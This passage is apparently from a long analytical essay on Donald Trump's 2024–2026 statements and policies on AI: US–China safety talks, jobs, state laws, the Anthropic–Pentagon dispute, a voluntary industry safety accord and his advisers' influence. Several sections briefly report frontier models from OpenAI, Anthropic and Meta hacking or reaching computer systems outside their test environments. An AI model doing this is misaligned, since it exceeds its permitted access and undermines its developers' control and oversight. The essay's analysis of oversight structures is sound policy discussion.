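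The agreement probably owed more to officials' preparation than to anything Trump said to Xi. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had focused on the channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the summit's steps were important because they created working groups that could stop disputes from escalating, although there was no major breakthrough. A week later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump was still refusing to cooperate with China on AI safety despite the progress at the summit.

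The two men met again in November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. On the 19th Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but that the technology also had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi again called for the two countries to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented the two leaders' approaches as contrasting.

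The Chinese foreign ministry's account makes the two leaders sound closer. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the ministry recorded Trump calling for cooperation on "super intelligence", without describing any safety mechanism the leaders had agreed. Beijing likes to appear as the responsible party, so it may have made a polite phrase sound like a commitment. But the ministry was probably reporting something he said, since Chinese officials normally write "AI" and "super intelligence" is his term. He may have meant only the dialogue the two governments had already announced.

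## Jobs: what he says AI will do to work

Trump also says that winning the AI race would put Americans to work. He told Tom Llamas of NBC News in February 2026 that AI will be "the greatest jobs producer", according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks with Tom Llamas of NBC News, 2.4.26* (2026). However, in a Pew Research Center survey cited in Tech Times UK's *Trump Says AI Will Create 'Millions and Millions' of Jobs* (2026), 64 per cent of the American public and 39 per cent of AI experts thought AI would lead to fewer jobs.

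Trump could mean that AI won't destroy jobs, that it will destroy some but create more, or that losing jobs is worth it to stay ahead of China. If he means the third, he should also be able to say what the people who lose their jobs will get.

### The end of speechwriters

In his first notable remark about AI and work, Trump cheerfully predicted that speechwriting would disappear as a profession. On Logan Paul's podcast in June 2024, moments after worrying about deepfakes, he said that "one of the top people" had heard he was about to give a speech. By Trump's account, the man went "click, click, click" and about 15 seconds later showed him a beautifully rewritten version, which he decided to use. When Paul asked what he had said to his speechwriter, Trump answered "You're fired!", his catchphrase from *The Apprentice* (Bedigan, 2024).

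The firing was a joke, but Spectrum News 13 thought Trump seemed serious about the profession. "One industry, I think, that will be gone are these wonderful speechwriters," he said. He didn't say when or where he had given the speech, so the story is hard to check. As president, he still employs speechwriters.

His remark about speechwriters remains his clearest example of AI replacing people, though he did not say what they would do instead. Speechwriting is skilled office work, which he has since seldom mentioned when asked about AI and employment.

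### Robots for jobs nobody fills

As president, Trump has talked much more about factories and building sites. When he announced the Stargate data-centre venture in January 2025, he said it would create over 100,000 American jobs "almost immediately".

That December he announced a new class of battleship, and a reporter asked where he would find the workers to build it. "We're going to need the help of robots," he said, adding that "we're going to be employing a lot of artificial things." The Daily Beast (2025) called the answer a "word salad". He explained the idea more clearly a few weeks later at a Ford factory in Michigan. Tony Dokoupil of CBS pointed out that Ford's chief executive could not fill 5,000 mechanic jobs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump hypes robots as 'big factor'*. "That means it's vibrant," Trump replied. He said workers were being trained rapidly and that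 the country "won't have enough people" without robotics, as IANS's *Trump touts manufacturing boom, backs robotics* reports.

This is a respectable argument about jobs that employers can't fill. A robot that does a job nobody would take costs no one a wage, and the American workforce is ageing while Trump restricts immigration. The argument doesn't apply to a graduate who applies for a hundred office jobs and gets none.

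### "That kills that question"

Trump gave his fullest answer on jobs in the NBC interview. When Llamas said AI was killing a lot of jobs, Trump replied, "No no, it's not killing," and said it would create a lot. When Llamas mentioned companies like Amazon, Trump said that AI "hasn't really started", because "these major plants haven't even been built". He then said that more people were working than at any time in the country's history, which he said "kills that question".

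The two men were partly talking about different things. Llamas meant software that already does some people's work, while Trump seems to have been thinking of data centers and the factories being built around the country.

His statistic was correct, according to an NBC fact-check cited in Axios' *From immigration to AI, 5 takeaways from Trump's NBC interview* (2026), although job growth had slowed sharply since he took office. But the number of people working usually rises with the population, so records are normal outside recessions, and a record total doesn't show how many more jobs there would have been without AI. His two answers also undercut each other, because if AI has hardly started, today's employment figures are no evidence about what it will do later.

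Trump ended with his better argument, telling Llamas that people had said the internet and robots would kill jobs too, and "you end up, if you're smart, doing great". Earlier technologies did destroy occupations while total employment kept growing, and economists consider this a serious reason for optimism about AI. The comparison is weakest if AI can also learn the new jobs it creates, which a power loom could not. "If you're smart" also leaves out many people, and being smart may not be enough for someone who is 58 and has spent a career in one trade.

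He conceded a little more on May 4, 2026, at a White House event for small businesses. According to Washington Examiner's *Trump says AI will probably kill jobs* (2026), he recalled telling somebody who feared AI would take jobs, "you're probably right, maybe a little bit", then said it would create a lot of them. He also claimed that unemployment was at its lowest since 1969, but The New Republic's *Try to Make Any Sense of This Trump Answer* gives the rate as 4.3 per cent that month, compared with 3.4 per cent in 2023 under Biden.

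On May 20 a reporter asked Trump what he would tell families who worried that their children would never find work. Trump cut in to say that "AI has been amazing", because more people were working than ever before, and soon moved on to Iran. Hours earlier, Meta had laid off 8,000 people. The New Republic said Trump's employment claim was untrue, but its evidence was the unemployment rate, which can rise even when the number of people with jobs hits a record. His figure was probably right again, but he had no reason to credit AI with it.

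### Which of the three claims he is making

Trump's remarks best fit the belief that AI will destroy some jobs and create more. He said so on May 4, and in September he told GB News, a British channel, that AI had "some negatives" which would sort themselves out. His flat denial to Llamas was about the present, so it doesn't contradict this.

Some forecasts support him. IBTimes UK's *'Need Help From Robots'* cites one in which automation eliminates 85 million jobs and creates 97 million. But those are totals, and the people who get the new jobs may live far from the people who lost the old ones and have quite different training.

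Trump has come closest to treating lost jobs as an acceptable consequence of AI in his July 2026 interview with CNBC. "AI, whether it's good or bad, we have it," he said, according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *Joe Kernen Interviews President Trump for CNBC in the Oval Office, 7.2.26* (2026). He also said that if the United States didn't lead in AI or cryptocurrency, China most likely would. These remarks could support an argument for accepting layoffs, but he was not discussing layoffs. When he does discuss them, he says they will be few, so he doesn't need to argue that they are worth it.

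### The missing office jobs

The most worrying recent figures concern people who were never hired. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

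Together, those last two numbers are a net gain of 3.7 million, so total employment can keep setting the records Trump likes to cite even as office work shrinks.

The estimate is much weaker as evidence that AI is responsible, and its source calls AI only a possible cause. The decline began about five months after the release of ChatGPT, when few companies could have reorganised their work around it. Interest rates had just risen from near zero to almost 5 per cent, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Trump boasted to Llamas that "we got rid of hundreds of thousands of federal workers", many of whom presumably worked in offices. The figure of 1.5 million also assumes that the old trend would have continued. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

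Layoff announcements don't settle whether AI is eliminating many jobs either. Employers had cited AI for 71,825 layoffs since 2023, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. That total is small compared with the well over a million people employers let go in an ordinary month. Some companies may also blame AI because it sounds better than admitting to poor sales.

Kevin Hassett, the director of Trump's National Economic Council, told CNBC in May 2026 that there was "no sign in the current data" of anyone losing a job to AI, Lee (2026) reports in *White House Says AI Has Not Yet Taken Jobs*. This could be literally true even if AI is doing real damage, because people who were never hired don't count as having lost a job. Hassett himself had warned of a "quiet time" for entry-level hiring, the Daily Caller News Foundation reports. The parents that the reporter asked Trump about on May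 20 were also worried about entry-level hiring, and a count of people already in work is a poor measure of their children's chances.

### "Let Data Reign"

In August 2026, with the midterm campaign under way, Trump began promoting data centres to the towns that were refusing them. He said at the White House that if he were a mayor or a governor he would "absolutely want" one, because "the jobs are enormous" and so were the taxes. Bedayn, Levy and Bauer (2026), in *Trump oblivious to voter fury about data centers*, noted that no candidate in a competitive race was using that message. Trump told Michael Cohen, his former lawyer, that communities rejecting data centres were "making a mistake" and giving up "tremendous amounts of jobs and money", according to Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"* (2026).

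On August 31, Trump posted that the only reason to refuse a data centre was wanting to be "backwards and poor", and that towns that preferred low taxes and "jobs all over the place" should "let Data Reign". Axios' *Let data reign* (2026) reports that the post drew rare frustration and confusion from his own followers.

Two days later, in an interview that Roll Call's *Bev Turner of GB News Interviews Donald Trump* (2026) dates to September 2, Bev Turner of GB News asked Trump whether enough was being done to protect workers. He said AI was already "creating millions and millions of jobs and these are construction jobs". He reasoned that computers have to be made in some form and that "they're created by man". Nine months earlier, he had expected robots to do much of the manufacturing.

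Data centre construction can't employ "millions and millions" of people. The entire American construction industry employs roughly 8 million, and most of them are working on houses, roads, schools and other projects.

Most of the jobs also end after a couple of years of construction, if the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, is typical. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that about 1,500 people were building it and that about 100 would work there full-time once it was finished. Chip factories would be a better example for Trump. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, has said its first three plants in Arizona will employ about 6,000 people. But when he brought up the Arizona plants on CNBC, he talked about America's share of chip production, not how many people would work there.

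The construction jobs are real, though. Investor Gavin Baker argues, according to Axios, that the AI boom is creating demand for electricians, plumbers, welders and other tradespeople. Building-trade unions have become some of the industry's most important allies. As long as companies keep building, crews can move from site to site, so their work can last much longer than any one project.

Trump's tax argument is stronger than his jobs argument. Baker cites Quincy, Washington, where data centres make up more than half of the local property-tax base. A town could sensibly accept a data centre for the tax revenue even if it employed nobody. But how much a place gains depends on what it gave up to attract the company. In Nevada, Aaron Ford, then the Democratic candidate for governor, estimated in August that the state's tax breaks for data centres were worth $200 million.

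None of this helps office workers much. A junior copywriter in Boston who loses her job is unlikely to retrain as an electrician and move to Abilene to work on a data centre, which might well run the software that replaced her.

### Bannon and Hawley

Some of the sharpest objections come from Trump's own side. Steve Bannon told Axios in May 2025 that nobody was considering how AI would "eviscerate" administrative, managerial and technology jobs for people under 30, and predicted that this would be a major issue in the 2028 election. His point about age is a good one, because people learn a profession by doing its dull junior work. A company that automates this work may save money now but be short of experienced staff in ten years.

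Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, went further by introducing a bill in November 2025 with Mark Warner, a Democrat. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department how AI was affecting their workforces, including positions they had decided not to fill. These reports would supply the information missing from the argument over the 1.5 million jobs, and would help Trump prove that AI creates more work than it destroys, if that is true.

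Hawley justified the bill by warning that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years, a forecast Amodei had made in May 2025. A year later the rate was 4.3 per cent, so Trump could fairly say that no such rise had happened yet, though most of the five years remained.

Populists could also challenge Trump by pointing to free trade with China. Its supporters argued that it would eliminate some American jobs but leave the country better off, much as he argues about AI. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues later estimated that competition from Chinese imports had led to the loss of at least 2 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011. The losses were heavily concentrated in particular towns, and Trump won in 2016 partly by telling people there that the experts had sold them out. He could reply that this time investment is coming into the country instead of leaving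 it. That distinction is fair for welders, who might find work through the investment, but less so for accountants.

### What he offers people who lose work

Trump has proposed very little specifically for people who lose their jobs to AI. When Llamas asked what he would say to them, he said AI would create jobs. His administration's July 2025 action plan recommended using existing Labor Department money to retrain workers displaced by AI, and Lee reports that a White House task force is monitoring AI's effect on employment. Trump mentioned neither the retraining nor the task force in his answers to Llamas or to the reporter on May 20.

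Trump comes closest to a proposal of his own when he talks about giving the public a share in AI companies. On June 5, 2026, he told reporters on Air Force One about "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner in the companies (Senate Democrats, *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One, 6.5.26*, 2026). He said this would make people rich, and was relaxed when a reporter pointed out that Bernie Sanders had proposed something similar. He answered "We'll see" when asked whether people would receive dividends.

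Trump seems to have seen a public stake in AI companies as a way to make AI more popular. He said that if Americans benefited from AI they would "like it better", and he did not connect the idea to lost jobs. But a stake could also work as a kind of insurance, because if AI companies grew rich by replacing workers, the public's shares would gain value as wages fell.

The sums also look small. CNBC's Joe Kernen asked Trump in July about reports that Altman was discussing giving the government 5 per cent of OpenAI, and Trump answered by talking about the 10 per cent stake he had taken in the chipmaker Intel. Five per cent of a company worth $1 trillion is $50 billion, or about $150 for each American, including someone who had lost a $60,000 salary.

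## Guardrails: which limits he accepts

Trump has used the word "guardrails" for several different things. In September 2026 he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong president with a high IQ. Eight weeks later he told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails. He may not have changed his mind, since a president who decides case by case what AI companies can do is also a kind of guardrail.

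Trump has spoken well of limiting an AI company through the president's own judgment, prosecution under existing laws, a government order against that company alone, or the company's own promises. He has usually opposed binding rules for the whole industry, though he has signed more of them than his rhetoric suggests.

### Biden's order and the state laws

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government when they were training one and to share their safety test results. At a rally in Iowa that December, Trump promised to cancel the order on his first day back in office, and he did so on January 20, 2025.

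His stated reasons had little to do with safety tests. In Iowa he also promised to ban the use of AI to censor Americans, and the Republican platform of July 2024 said Biden's order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The order also covered discrimination, workers and privacy, so Trump could dislike most of it without having an opinion on testing. The censorship ban he promised would itself be a rule about AI, and in July 2025 he signed a much narrower version, an order telling federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of "ideological neutrality".

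By late 2025 he was mainly targeting state AI laws. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July to strip a moratorium on such laws out of his tax and spending bill. On December 8 he posted that there must be "only One Rulebook" and that no company could seek "50 Approvals every time they want to do something". Three days later he signed an order for the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. In the same order he threatened some states' broadband funding and told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state ones. A president can't cancel a state law by himself, so the order has to rely on lawsuits and threats to funding.

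He has a point about fifty sets of rules, because a company that can't sell a different version of its model in each state has to follow the strictest law. But "50 Approvals" misdescribes the best-known of these laws. California's, which Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, not to get approval before they release anything.

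In December 2025, Trump was asking Congress to write a single national rulebook for AI. He wanted it to be "minimally burdensome", in the order's phrase, and he wanted to leave state child-protection laws in place. So he accepted some federal regulation, but he thought it should be light and that the states should mostly stay out of it. The weakness of this position is that if the states hold back and Congress never passes anything, the country ends up with no rulebook at all.

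### The controls he has signed

Trump has nonetheless signed several government controls on AI, including the Take It Down Act. His June 2026 order on vetting models before release goes further in one respect than Biden's order, under which companies reported the results of their own tests. Under Trump's order, federal officials examine the model for up to a month.

He also restricts who can use American chips. Days before he spoke against AI regulation in China in November 2026, his government moved to restrict several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips and servers, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). This is regulation, and it costs American chipmakers and their customers money.

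Most of these measures target those who might do harm with AI, such as forgers, hackers and a rival government, which fits the dangers Trump had been describing since 2024. None requires American companies to train their models more slowly. The June order comes closest because it involves a month's wait, but it applies only to finished models.

In April 2026, Trump agreed that the government should have safeguards such as a "kill switch". He didn't say whether he meant a mechanism that every developer must install, which would need a binding rule, or the power to switch off one company's model, which would need only a presidential order. He may not have thought about it.

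### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Trump's fiercest fight over limits on AI was with Anthropic, which had a contract with the Pentagon but would not let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose.

On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out. He posted that he would never allow a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" to dictate how the military fights, and that such decisions belonged to the commander-in-chief. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, moved to designate Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage.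 Anthropic went to court over the designation.

Trump has a respectable argument for buying from a company other than Anthropic. Unlike the president, Anthropic is unelected, so it arguably shouldn't have the power to decide in the middle of a war which operations its product will support. If Americans want to forbid autonomous weapons, Congress can do so. Anthropic had declined to sell its product for two purposes, and other companies were willing to take the work. The supply-chain label went further than switching suppliers, because it could also cost Anthropic business with the Pentagon's other contractors.

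The government has also restricted Anthropic on nearly opposite grounds, judging its technology too dangerous to release. It temporarily banned one of the company's models and stalled the release of Mythos, though these may be the same episode. Trump seems to have been referring to something like this in September when he boasted that he had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

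A prosecutor normally needs a crime, or at least an attempt at one, but stopping something that is only "potentially" bad means acting on a forecast. Trump apparently accepts such precaution from his own administration, though he accused safety advocates of exaggerating to get governments to do the same.

In the two episodes, Anthropic got in trouble first for refusing to let the government use its models, and then for having models that the government didn't want other people to use. A company can learn from this only that it should stay on good terms with the president, not what standard it has to meet. Published rules would be more predictable, even if they were stricter.

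### The executive and the color orange

Trump gave another example of personal control in an interview with CBS's *60 Minutes*, broadcast on November 8, 2026. He said somebody had reported the head of "one of the big" AI companies to the government for "doing something bad with AI". According to Trump, officials then asked the executive, "Do you like the color orange?", and told him to go home and kiss his wife and children good night, because he would be in jail in the morning. Trump said the executive had not acted "maliciously" and "totally changed everything" after the threat.

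Trump wouldn't name the man or describe what he had done. Yildirim (2026), in *Trump Claims His Administration Threatened to Jail AI Executive*, reasons that the wife and children Trump mentioned seem to rule out Altman, who is married to a man, and Amodei, who has no children. That assumes Trump got the family details right. Nobody can check the story, and Trump tells many in which a powerful man gives in to him.

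The story is a poor example of law enforcement because it doesn't identify a law the executive broke. Officials can't jail someone overnight for doing "something bad". They need evidence of a particular crime, and many crimes require intent, which Trump's remark about malice makes less likely here. If the executive had broken a law, it is strange that he avoided prosecution by promising to behave. Otherwise, the officials were making a threat they couldn't carry out, and a company with good lawyers might challenge such a threat next time.

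The story helps explain what Trump thinks a guardrail is. In September he had promised to "rein things in if we have to", and in this story that meant a tip-off, a frightening conversation and a quick surrender. Such a threat can work very well on a person, and it is usually faster than rules. But it depends on somebody reporting the problem, and OpenAI took days to notice the attack on Hugging Face.

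### The Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI's signer was its president, Greg Brockman. Amazon and Microsoft, which also train their own models, were not among the six.

The document is short, with one page of text and one of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

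1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, both in training and after release. They should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
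4. A committee of independent board members who receive reports from everyone above and make sure that the company acts on them.

Large companies already handle their accounts in a similar way, so that no single person can hide a problem. Staff record the transactions, internal auditors check the staff, an outside firm checks the company, and an audit committee of the board hears from all of them.

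On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). If that is right, it suggests why the board committee might matter. A committee that hears directly from the safety team could stop executives from ignoring such warnings, if it is willing to confront the chief executive. OpenAI's board tried that in November 2023 when it dismissed Altman, but he was back within five days. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace directors who oppose him.

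The Accord also lacks two safeguards that corporate accounting has. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had an outside auditor and an audit committee, and neither stopped the fraud. Congress responded with a law that made executives personally certify the accounts, with prison for knowingly certifying false ones, and created a body to inspect the auditors. Mascellino reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish AI safety standards, which implies that an auditor starting now would have few agreed standards to audit against.

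Trump told reporters that the agreement was "morally binding", which implies that it isn't legally binding, and he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also compared the document to "a constitution", although courts can normally enforce a constitution.

Of the six companies, all but xAI had made similar voluntary promises to Biden in 2023, including outside testing of their models. Those promises didn't prevent the incidents of 2026, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached computer systems outside their test environments. The Accord is more specific about who inside a company should check what, so it may work better. This part of Trump's approach to AI is much the same as Biden's, although Trump had presented his approach as a clean break.

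### Could self-policing work?

Self-regulation has sometimes worked in dangerous industries. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear operators set up an institute whose inspectors visited and graded each plant. The operators took this seriously because another bad accident at any plant could have ruined them all. AI companies may now be in a similar position. Basu describes the Accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet, and another serious failure could lead to much harsher rules for all of them.

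But the nuclear institute was backed by a federal regulator that could shut a plant down, while the Accord is backed by Trump. He can still put pressure on companies by canceling contracts, holding up a model's release and sending people to hint to executives that they could go to prison. A company that watched what happened to Anthropic has good reason to keep a promise to him even if no court would enforce it.

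He will presumably use this power on the things he cares about. He might well punish a company whose model helped criminals rob a bank, but he is less likely to punish one for neglecting alignment monitoring, because he has said the danger it guards against is a hoax.

That makes his signature rather surprising. The Accord includes a request that companies prevent models from hacking into other people's systems in ways their makers didn't intend, which is a form of loss of control. Trump signed it fifteen days after his "hoax" posts, on the same day he again dismissed the fears as a Democratic hoax. Perhaps he sees such behavior in a test as an ordinary defect, like faulty brakes, unrelated to robots taking over, and many engineers would partly agree. He may also have paid more attention to the ceremony than to the text.

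The participants disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done. The document Trump signed leaves room for both readings. It mentions that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense, but it doesn't call for this or commit anyone to it.

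### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a committee of senior officials. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the defence and treasury secretaries and Sacks among the other members. The committee has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

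Trump described the task differently, without mentioning risk. In the post quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), he wrote that the Force would coordinate the government's effort "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and that it would also protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. A reader of the post alone would expect a committee to promote the industry, but the assignment Ruberry describes includes deciding how far the government should supervise it.

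The post didn't give the Force any power to inspect a company, block a model or fine anyone. Committees like this usually have only the powers their members already hold, which in this case are considerable. The FTC can order companies to hand over information about their business, and it can act against companies that deceive their customers. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its published promises about privacy. The Accord is also a set of published promises, so an FTC chairman who wanted to could perhaps give this morally binding agreement some legal force. The case would be difficult, because the companies made the promises to the president rather than to consumers, and promised only what they "should" do.

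The choice of leaders fits the dangers Trump recognises. An intelligence chief looks for foreign enemies, and the FTC looks for companies that cheat people. Neither specialises in AI that escapes its developers' control. They could bring in people who do, and the report would be the first evidence of whether they had.

### What he said in November

Five days after Trump's party lost both houses of Congress, *60 Minutes* broadcast its interview with him. The interviewer asked whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China, and Trump answered that the risks could be managed. "I don't mind guardrails," he said. He was open to working on them with Democrats, but he didn't want regulations to put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) interpreted his remarks as showing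 some openness to safeguards but called the extent of that openness unclear.

Trump's "I don't mind" suggests that he would accept guardrails other people proposed, but he named none that he wanted himself. He also justified his caution by saying that China had no such restrictions, which is wrong. Since 2023 China has required companies that offer chatbots to the public to register them, and many must first pass a security assessment. These rules are largely about political content, so he could fairly say that they do little about the dangers Amodei describes. But they do slow releases, and Chinese companies have still stayed within months of American ones.

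Eleven days later, on November 19, he spoke to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be very careful in managing those bad elements". His next sentence began "So we oppose any form of", and reporters disagree about the word that followed.

Two reports of Trump's APEC speech differ on an important word. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on notes by the White House press pool, reports that he opposed "robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports "globalist regulation". If he said "robust", he was rejecting any strong rules, presumably including American ones, less than two weeks after telling CBS that he was open to working with Democrats. If he said "globalist", he was only repeating what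 he had told the United Nations in September, and the speech had no bearing on American law.

"Globalist" seems somewhat more likely than "robust". He had attacked a "globalist scheme" for AI two months earlier, he was addressing foreign leaders, and "any form of robust regulation" is an odd phrase, since robust regulation is already one form of regulation. But pool reporters are supposed to record the exact words, and other outlets also printed "robust". Either way, he went on to reject "anything to control and stifle SI". IANS reports that in the remarks the pool circulated, he didn't announce a new order or bill or name any rule he wanted to withdraw.

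### Whether his position changed

The evidence that Trump's position changed is mainly a shift in tone. PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026) described him on September 14 as rejecting calls for greater oversight. In November he was talking about bad elements and guardrails, and offering to work with the other party. He had also taken some action in the meantime by signing the Accord and setting up the Force.

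Trump's November remarks are very close to what he had said before the "hoax" posts of September 14. In April he had agreed that there should be safeguards, and in Ireland on September 13 he had allowed that guardrails were possible. The posts therefore look like an exception to his usual position.

In nearly all of these cases, Trump accepts a limit on AI if he or someone who answers to him decides when it applies, and if he thinks it won't make the country lose its lead. This explains why he could cancel Biden's testing rules and later have his own officials vet models, and why he could fight the states and Anthropic over limits they had chosen. It also explains the chip restrictions, which he has relaxed for Nvidia when it suited him. The Accord fits a little less well because it leaves the checking to the companies, but he called them together to sign it, and it doesn't prevent him from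 stepping in.

The Take It Down Act is the clearest exception. Trump signed it happily, and prosecutors and the FTC can enforce it whatever he thinks of a particular case. But it places very little burden on the leading AI companies, and hardly anyone in Congress opposed it.

A position this loose also fits almost anything he says, so the fit is weak evidence that he holds it. A harder test would be a bill that let an independent regulator block an American company's model without the president's approval. If Trump signed one, he would have accepted a kind of guardrail he has so far resisted, and he would have meant more by "I don't mind" than it seemed.

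## Do his words follow his advisers?

A common complaint about Trump is that he repeats whoever spoke to him last, and the people who speak to him about AI disagree sharply. He had dinner with Amodei six weeks before he told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails. The timing is weak evidence that the dinner influenced him, because he had already allowed that guardrails were possible two weeks before it.

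### Two explanations and five questions

A stable view is a claim that Trump repeats across years, audiences and advisers. An echo is a claim he takes up soon after an adviser makes it, in similar words, and drops after hearing the opposite. If his remarks on AI express stable views, they should stay the same when his staff changes, and an adviser who disagrees with him should not change them, however often they meet. If they are echoes, they should shift back and forth depending on which adviser he has heard from, and a record of his recent calls should predict fairly well what he will say next.

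He may also learn from what people tell him. A claim he picked up at a dinner and still makes two years later began as repetition, but it is now his own view. Most people presumably form their opinions about technology this way.

Five questions help to tell these apart:

1. What had the adviser said, and when?
2. When were the two in contact?
3. Had Trump said it before?
4. Does his wording match the adviser's?
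5. Did he drop it after hearing the opposite?

Timing alone is weak evidence that an adviser influenced Trump, because he talks to technology executives so often that almost anything he says about AI will follow a conversation with one of them. Whether the claim was new for him and whether he kept making it matter more.

### The dinner at Sacks's house

On June 6, 2024, Sacks hosted a fundraiser for Trump at his home in San Francisco. Brown, in *Silicon Valley's Trump Shift Begins Now*, called it "glitzy" and was unsure how seriously to take Trump's courtship of the technology industry. Two weeks later, Trump was a guest on Sacks's podcast, in an episode dated June 20 (All-In, *In conversation with President Trump*, 2024). He said he had realised "when we were at David's house", talking to "a lot of geniuses from Silicon Valley", that they needed "electricity at levels that nobody's ever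 experienced before" to lead in AI. According to Gizmodo's *Donald Trump Spews Word Salad About AI During All-In Podcast*, he then immediately began talking about windmills and dead birds.

It is rare for Trump to say where he got an idea. The claim also seems to have been new. He hadn't brought up electricity when he talked about AI with Bartiromo in February, but he did on Logan Paul's podcast, released a week after the fundraiser. (If Paul recorded the episode before June 6, Trump had heard about electricity somewhere else first.)

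Trump continued to talk about the electricity AI needs, though. When he announced Stargate in January 2025, he said "we have an emergency" and promised to get the data centres and their power supply built. Two days later he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the United States would need double the energy it had. He also said that letting companies build power plants beside their data centres was largely his own idea. In September 2025 he was still assuring technology executives that "we're making it very easy for you in terms of electric capacity", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Basks in Tech Leaders’ Spending Vows at White House Dinner* (2025).

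The "geniuses" were right that AI needs a lot of power, but the doubling is hard to justify. In December 2024, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres would use 6.7 to 12 per cent of the country's electricity by 2028.

So Trump probably learned this from people in Sacks's circle. It was easy for him to keep believing because it gave him a new reason to favour the fossil fuels he already liked and to dislike wind power, and because hardly anyone around him argued the opposite. The nearest thing to a counterargument was DeepSeek's cheap model in January 2025, which suggested that AI might need less computing than people thought. Trump welcomed the savings but kept talking about electricity.

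### From "psyop" to "conspiracy"

Basu reports that Sacks counts former Biden officials as part of his "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks and his co-hosts made their "psyop" claim in the first episode after Coxon's resignation. According to Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, that was three days before Trump's call to Huang, so the episode was on September 11. Trump published his "conspiracy" posts on the day of the call.

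In his posts, Trump made the same basic accusation as the podcast hosts, that somebody organised the panic, and like them he linked it to the Democrats or the election. But in the posts that reporters quoted, he used neither of Sacks's terms, "psyop" and "Doomer Industrial Complex". He wrote about a "SICK conspiracy", and he added China, climate activists and the opponents of data centres. He left out the most specific part of the hosts' theory, that the campaign was a response to the threat from open-source AI.

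Trump had made similar accusations about the Russia investigation and global warming long before the podcast. Basu describes him as adding his own grievances to a story his Silicon Valley allies were already telling, which seems about right.

It isn't clear how the story reached Trump. No report mentions a phone call between him and Sacks that weekend, though Sacks has direct access to him and Trump was following the podcast closely enough to phone its conference. He could equally have seen the story in the pro-Trump posts that his aide Natalie Harp prints out for him.

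Trump then heard the opposite view from Amodei, whom he had accused, at a dinner on September 27. Two days later he called the fears a Democratic hoax. He may have got the conspiracy theory from Sacks, but hearing from its main target didn't persuade him to drop it. By November he was talking about "bad elements" that needed managing, though he had not taken back the accusation.

### Altman in Dallas

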